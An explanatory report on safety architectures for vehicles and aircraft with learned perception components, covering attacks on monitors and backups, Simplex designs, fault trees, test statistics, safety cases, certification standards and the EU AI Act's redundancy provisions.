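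Attacks on a model can also increase the load on its safeguards. In the tests of *ConfGuard*, a part of the monitor that checks the language model's output intervened on 63% of ordinary queries for one model and 82% of attacked ones, or 30% more often. For another model, the share rose from 65% to 70%. The average rate on ordinary queries was therefore too low to use for planning capacity, but the rate for the most demanding class of queries was high enough for all five models tested.

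Some of the monitors described earlier would be easy to exploit in this way. Strong image noise made one runway monitor reject every picture, so anyone who could cause such noise could switch off the runway detector. A similar attack on a car could cause an emergency stop on a motorway.

With two channels, no voting rule protects a car against both attacks that hide objects and attacks that cause needless stops. If either channel can make the car brake, an attacker who controls one can stop the car at will, but if both must agree, that attacker can prevent it from braking. A majority vote among three channels resists both attacks, but only if the attacker controls just one channel and the other two are right.

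### Verified backups and isolated computers

A verified safety channel such as Perception Simplex resists attacks that hide an obstacle from the neural network. Its lidar algorithm responds to the shape of a surface, so a printed pattern that defeats camera-based detection does not affect it.

The lidar remains exposed to attack. The proofs by Bansal and colleagues assume correct and timely measurements and explicitly leave corrupted signals to other methods. The guarantee no longer applies if an attacker removes an obstacle's lidar points, and adding points may make the car brake for an obstacle that does not exist.

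A safety channel that uses the network's lane output, as in Synergistic Simplex, gives an attacker another way to attack the system. If the network misses an obstacle, wrong lanes can keep the safety channel from braking for it. The two errors may rarely coincide in ordinary driving, but an attacker would try to cause both. A single altered image might be enough if the lane and obstacle outputs come from the same encoder.

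Isolation protects against a different kind of attacker, one who breaks into the computer. In the design described in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, an intruder who takes over the network's domain can send bad commands but cannot change the safe controller or drive the motors directly. The hypervisor can also detect abnormal behaviour in a domain from outside, shut the domain down and restore a trusted copy. The study did not test this function. Restoring the copy would also interrupt the network's service, which may be the attacker's only goal.

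Both domains still depend on one chip and one hypervisor, so an intruder who controls the hypervisor controls both domains. Isolation also does not help if the data are false before they reach the computer. The rover's safe domain gets obstacle distances from the same lidar as the network, so it would act on manipulated distances as if they were real.

### Testing the whole system

Most of these studies measured how often a model or monitor gave a wrong answer. A vehicle's safety also depends on whether the backup takes over in time. A test that other researchers can repeat could follow these steps:

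1. State the attacker's access, knowledge and goal, and how many attempts the attacker may make.
2. Fix all the thresholds before the attacks begin.
3. Let the attacker optimise against the complete system, including its monitor and switching logic. Include types of attack that the developers did not use in training.
4. Run the same scenarios without an attack, with a random disturbance of the same size, and with the attack.
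5. Publish the scenarios, the settings and the result of every run.

Running the random disturbance separately shows how much of the damage comes from the attacker's choices and how much any disturbance of that size would cause.

In an invented example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle 1,000 times while an attacker tries to hide that vehicle. The network misses it 600 times. The monitor rejects 450 of these wrong outputs and accepts 150, so the residual hazard is 0.15. The monitor also rejects 80 of the 400 correct outputs, an availability loss of 0.08. After the 450 justified rejections, the backup stops the car in time 430 times and too late 20 times. If every accepted error leads to a crash, there are 150 + 20 = 170 collisions.

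The attack therefore succeeds against the network 60% of the time but against the whole system 17% of the time. The monitor's 75% detection rate alone is not enough to calculate either figure. The testers should also record the speed of each collision, because a design that reduces the crash speed from 80 km/h to 10 km/h has prevented most of the harm even though the attack still counts as a success. To test attacks meant to cause needless stops, they would repeat the runs on an empty road and record how often and how hard the car brakes and how long it takes to continue.

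A run of failed attacks is weaker evidence of reliability than a run without random faults. If 300 independent trials under ordinary conditions produce no failure, the failure rate is below 1% at 95% confidence. The same calculation for 300 failed attacks applies only to that attacker, using those methods and that number of attempts, and the next attacker can learn from the failures.

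## How the safety of an architecture is argued and certified

Before a vehicle or machine goes into service, its maker has to show that its networks, monitors and backups are together safe enough. Engineers usually start with a safety target for the complete system and divide it among the parts. They then collect evidence that each part meets its share and that the parts don't fail together.

### Dividing a target among the parts

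Suppose a car is allowed to fail to brake for an obstacle at most once in 10⁸ hours. Sensing, computing and the brakes must all work, so their failure rates add. The designer could allow 5 × 10⁻⁹ failures per hour for sensing, 3 × 10⁻⁹ for computing and 2 × 10⁻⁹ for the brakes. If two independent sensing channels can each make the car brake, sensing fails only when both channels fail. Counting each hour as one trial, each channel can fail about once in 14,000 hours, because (7 × 10⁻⁵)² is about 5 × 10⁻⁹.

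Failure rates suit random hardware faults, which engineers can count. For systematic faults, standards mostly use integrity levels instead. In *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, Salay and Czarnecki (2018) examined this approach in ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for malfunctions. The standard lists 83 software methods, such as coding rules, inspections and tests, and recommends them more or less strongly depending on the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL). Developers don't have to measure the software's error rate, because enough rigour is assumed to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

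Many of these methods don't work for a learned component. Nobody can completely specify what a pedestrian looks like or inspect a network's weights for bad logic. Salay and Czarnecki calculated how much of the recommended verification and testing remains usable with each problem, weighting strongly recommended methods more heavily. Without a specification, about half of each remains usable, even if engineers can read the program. With a specification but an unreadable program, 97% of the testing remains usable but only 26% of the verification. A pedestrian detector has both problems. Designers therefore try to assign the demanding integrity level to a simpler component.

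### A simple monitor at DAL A

Under certain conditions, aviation certification guidance allows a complex function to meet a less strict development assurance level (DAL) if a simple monitor checks it. Suppose a function guides an aircraft to the runway, and wrong guidance could cause a crash. A single-channel design would have to meet DAL A, the strictest level. Fenn and colleagues explain that if a simple monitor checks the guidance and disconnects it when it is wrong, the monitor could carry DAL A and the complex function DAL C. Wrong guidance then reaches the aircraft only if both fail. The aircraft must be able to do without the guidance or have a backup that also meets DAL A.

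For a learned function inside such a safety wrapper, Fenn and colleagues list what current processes require:

- The learned function must itself reach at least DAL C. Designers may claim the reduction only once, so they cannot lower the level again if they have already used the same argument higher up in the aircraft's design.
- The monitor must correctly detect every failure condition of the function under all operating conditions.
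- No failure of the function may make the monitor fail.

They think isolation could satisfy the last requirement but doubt that a learned function can satisfy the other two. The runway experiment described earlier supports this doubt, because three monitors together caught only about half of the network's errors.

Independence also depends on where the designer draws the boundary between the parts. If one routine prepares the camera image for both the network and the monitor, an error in it would affect both, so the routine must be developed to the same level as the monitor, DAL A. The alternative is for the monitor to receive the raw data and prepare them itself.

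### ASIL decomposition in cars

ISO 26262 has a similar rule, called ASIL decomposition. It lets a designer replace one ASIL D requirement with two redundant requirements on independent parts, in one of three combinations:

| One part | Other part |
|---|---|
| ASIL C | ASIL A |
| ASIL B | ASIL B |
| ASIL D | QM |

QM means ordinary quality management, with no special safety requirements. A learned function in a car may need no ASIL if the other part meets ASIL D, whereas one in an aircraft must still reach DAL C.

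After decomposition, each part must satisfy the original safety requirement by itself. The developers must also show that no common cause can disable both parts and that a failure of one cannot spread to the other. Decomposition doesn't relax the target for random hardware failures. ASILs describe rigour in development, so multiplying the levels of two ASIL B parts doesn't give a failure rate.

Whether a monitor qualifies as the second part depends on the requirement. A simple limiter can meet a requirement that the car never brake hard without cause, by blocking hard braking unless radar confirms an obstacle. But if the car must brake for every pedestrian in its path, the second part has to detect pedestrians or obstacles independently, as the lidar detector in Perception Simplex does. Neither the limiter nor a monitor that only rejects unfamiliar images can do this.

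### A fault tree with a shared cause

A fault tree works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. Engineers multiply the probabilities of events that must occur together, provided the events are independent, and add the probabilities of rare events when any one of them is enough.

Take a car with a learned obstacle detector, a monitor and a simple fallback that stops the car. In this invented example:

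- The detector makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours.
- The monitor misses 1% of these errors and raises a false alarm once in 100 hours.
- The fallback fails dangerously in one of every 1,000 takeovers.
- Once in 10,000 hours, low sun blinds the camera that all three parts use, and none of them can prevent an accident.

| Path to an accident | Calculation | Rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Detector wrong, monitor misses it | 10⁻³ × 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
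| Detector wrong, monitor reacts, fallback fails | 10⁻³ × 0.99 × 10⁻³ | 0.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| False alarm, fallback fails | 10⁻² × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Low sun blinds the shared camera | 10⁻⁴ | 10.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Total | | 12.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

A designer who considered only the first two paths would underestimate the accident rate by a factor of 11. The shared camera causes 83% of the total, so a monitor that misses a tenth as many errors would reduce the total by only 7%. If the monitor and the fallback instead have their own sensor, and an event that defeats all three parts occurs only once in a million hours, the total falls to 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, less than a fifth of the original.

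False alarms also add risk, because each one switches the car to an imperfect fallback. If the designer of the improved car tightens the monitor's threshold, and the monitor then misses half as many errors but raises five times as many false alarms, the accident rate increases from 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5.7 × 10⁻⁵.

The fault tree's result depends on the accuracy of its inputs. The detector's error rate has the weakest support, because the field has no accepted method for determining it. The monitor's 1% is an average, and the monitor may do much worse on the images that are hardest for the detector. The tree also omits any cause that nobody thought of, such as reflective strips on a dummy.

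### What failure-free testing can prove

Testing can supply some of the missing numbers. If a system fails with probability p in each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The 95% bounds in earlier sections come from this rule. It also applies to hours of operation, so demonstrating a rate of at most one failure in a billion hours takes three billion hours without a failure. If one failure occurs during the test, the bound rises to 4.7/n and the test must run for 4.7 billion hours in total.

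The formula assumes independent trials, an unchanged system and test conditions that match those in service. A fleet that drives the same sunny streets every day accumulates hours quickly, but those hours provide little evidence about its safety in snow.

Testing the parts separately takes less time than testing the whole system. To show that the monitor in the fault tree misses no more than 1% of the detector's errors, testers need about 300 errors, and the monitor must catch all of them. At one error per 1,000 hours, that takes 300,000 hours of driving, which a large fleet can manage. Showing that it misses no more than 0.01% takes 30,000 errors and 30 million hours. As with Mobileye's two channels, combining the results still requires separate evidence that the parts fail independently.

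### Fault injection and the choice of faults

Fault injection avoids much of the wait for errors by causing them deliberately. Testers can corrupt an image or a model weight 300 times and count how often the monitor reacts, instead of driving 300,000 hours. They can also test parts that normal operation seldom uses, such as the switch to a backup computer.

The result is the share of injected faults that the safeguards handle, known as coverage. To turn it into a failure rate, engineers need to know how often each type of fault occurs in service:

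failure rate = Σ λᵢ(1 − cᵢ)

where λᵢ is the rate of dangerous faults of type i and cᵢ is the coverage for that type.

Coverage depends on the fault model, which specifies the types of fault that testers inject and how often. A coverage figure published without its fault model is therefore almost meaningless. Suppose a range check catches 95% of faults that produce huge numbers but none that turn numbers into zeros. If 90% of the injected faults produce huge numbers and the rest produce zeros, coverage is about 86%. If half produce zeros, coverage falls to about 48%. In the simulated graphics processor described earlier, about half of the silently corrupted values became zeros.

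The problem is harder for perception errors. Deleting an obstacle from the detector's output, as in the Perception Simplex tests, shows whether the safety channel brakes, but not whether the conditions that make a detector miss real obstacles would also mislead the safety channel.

The 3/n rule also applies to injected faults, but only to faults drawn in the same way as those tested. If a system survives 10,000 random single-bit flips, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of such flips would defeat it. The result doesn't cover a permanently broken circuit, two faults at once, or an attacker who chooses which bits to flip.

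### Safety cases and defeaters

A safety case is a documented argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. According to Salay and Czarnecki, a safety case in ISO 26262 links each hazard to the requirements that address it and to the results of verification and testing. For new technology, developers increasingly argue directly about how the system behaves, because showing that they followed an established process is less convincing when that process was written for ordinary software.

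Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), from the British safety consultancy Adelard, published templates for such arguments about autonomous systems with learned components. A case starts with a claim such as "the car is adequately safe", which is too vague to test. The developers break it down into more precise claims until evidence can support each one directly. They also have to justify each breakdown. For example, proving that the detector, monitor and brakes each work supports the claim about the car only if they also work together.

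The template for a monitor includes recovery actions and three guards, which check the environment, the system's health and the system's behaviour. These guards correspond roughly to the ODD monitors, computer health checks and Simplex switches described earlier. The developers must justify the combination as well as each guard, because three good guards may all miss the same situation.

Bloomfield and colleagues then list defeaters, which are reasons why the argument might fail. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that a claim is false. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for the claim, even though the claim may be true. Suppose developers claim that their monitor catches 99% of the detector's dangerous errors, because it caught all 300 errors in a test. An assessor might raise these objections:

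| Objection | Type | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| In a separate test in fog, the monitor caught only 80 of 100 errors | Rebutting | Restrict the claim and the car's operation to clear weather |
| The test images came from the simulator that produced the training images | Undercutting | Repeat the test with recorded street scenes |
| The 300 errors came from only ten scenes | Undercutting | Collect errors from many more scenes |
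| The developers have retrained the detector since the test | Undercutting | Repeat the test with the new weights |

Each response adds claims and evidence to the case or narrows its existing claims. If the case restricts the car to clear weather, for instance, it must also claim that the car can recognise fog.

New defeaters can also appear after release. If a safety case had claimed that Waymo's June 2026 update would keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes, the incidents that began in October would have rebutted that claim, however good the earlier test results were.

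Listing defeaters makes it harder for developers to collect only favourable evidence, but it doesn't reliably quantify the remaining doubt. Bloomfield and colleagues call calculating confidence a research topic and expect that in many situations assessors will have to judge whether each defeater still matters. Competent assessors could disagree, and the list will omit any defeater that nobody has thought of.

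### Standards for learned components

The general reference for industry is ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, a technical report that gives guidance instead of binding requirements. It covers three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment that a conventional safety function protects, and as a tool for developing safety functions. A learned pedestrian detector that triggers emergency braking is in the first category, so the detector itself needs much stronger evidence than the learned controller in a Simplex architecture, which is in the second.

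The TS 22440 series is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. According to *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards body DIN, Part 1 sets requirements for architectures, among other subjects, for use with existing safety standards. BSI, the British standards body, adds that the document covers how security threats can affect safety. The series was still in preparation in spring 2026. The comment period for a committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains examples, closed on 11 April.

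Carmakers also have to consider two older standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken processor. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough, such as a detector that overlooks a road worker. Duplicate computers therefore help with only the first standard. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) extends both to learned components. ISO published it in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification, a preliminary kind of standard. It treats architectural measures as one means of reducing risk, alongside measures for data, training and testing, and doesn't prescribe one architecture for every car.

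ASTM F3269 is the aviation document closest to the designs in earlier sections. Its 2021 edition describes runtime assurance, the general pattern that includes Simplex. According to Fenn and colleagues, engineers using this pattern must develop the monitors, the switch and the backup more rigorously than the complex function. This is hard for camera perception because many monitors for unfamiliar inputs are themselves learned.

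Two other aviation efforts focus on how engineers develop the learned component. The aerospace standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been preparing joint guidance, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, and the European regulator EASA has issued its own. Fenn and colleagues reviewed early versions of both in 2023 and found candidate objectives for the development process. Such objectives could help a learned function reach DAL C, but they don't show that a monitor detects the function's failures.

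### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act mentions redundancy but doesn't require it. Under the European Commission's *Article 15*, high-risk AI systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and their robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", including backup or fail-safe plans. A manufacturer can therefore use another method that achieves the required result. These systems must also be resilient to attacks, but the choice of technical solution again depends on the circumstances.

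*Recital 75*, which explains the Act's intent, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms for safely interrupting operation when certain anomalies occur. Interrupting operation is enough for machines that can safely stop at once, but not for a car on a motorway or an aircraft in flight.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include safety components of road traffic management and electricity supply. The duties start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. A product model already on the market by then can stay on sale unless its design changes significantly.

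Even then, Article 15 won't apply directly to most of the machines discussed so far. For products in Section B of Annex I, which include cars and aircraft, EU lawmakers must write comparable requirements into the laws for each sector. The 2026 regulation moved machinery to Section B as well, and it obliges the Commission to add the relevant requirements to the Machinery Regulation, with effect by 2 August 2028.

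Under the regulation, a part is a safety component if its purpose is to reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A learned monitor qualifies because of its purpose. A learned controller that only improves performance would qualify if its failure were dangerous. Its manufacturer might argue that a verified backup removes the danger, and so the controller isn't a safety component. The regulation doesn't settle whether the architecture can change the controller's classification in this way.

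Manufacturers also lack most of the technical standards that would help them show compliance. If a system conforms to an officially published harmonised standard, the authorities presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Designers therefore have no harmonised standard for how much redundancy would satisfy Article 15.

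### How well researchers have tested their designs

A 2025 mapping study of software architectures for AI-based vehicles indicates how much evidence exists. Its two reviewers searched three databases and found 1,520 unique papers. They kept 141 after reading titles, abstracts and full texts, and 38 of these answered their research questions.

Redundancy was among the most common safety patterns in the 38 papers, and runtime monitoring was also common. More than half of the proposed designs had not been validated or evaluated. Most of the others had been tested only in simulations or experiments, and just one application of deep neural networks had undergone an industrial case study. Few papers reported designs that had been implemented and evaluated in large-scale real use.

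The sample is small and depends on the search terms, so it probably omits relevant work, including unpublished tests by manufacturers. But a company that adopts one of these published designs will usually have to produce most of the evidence for its own safety case.
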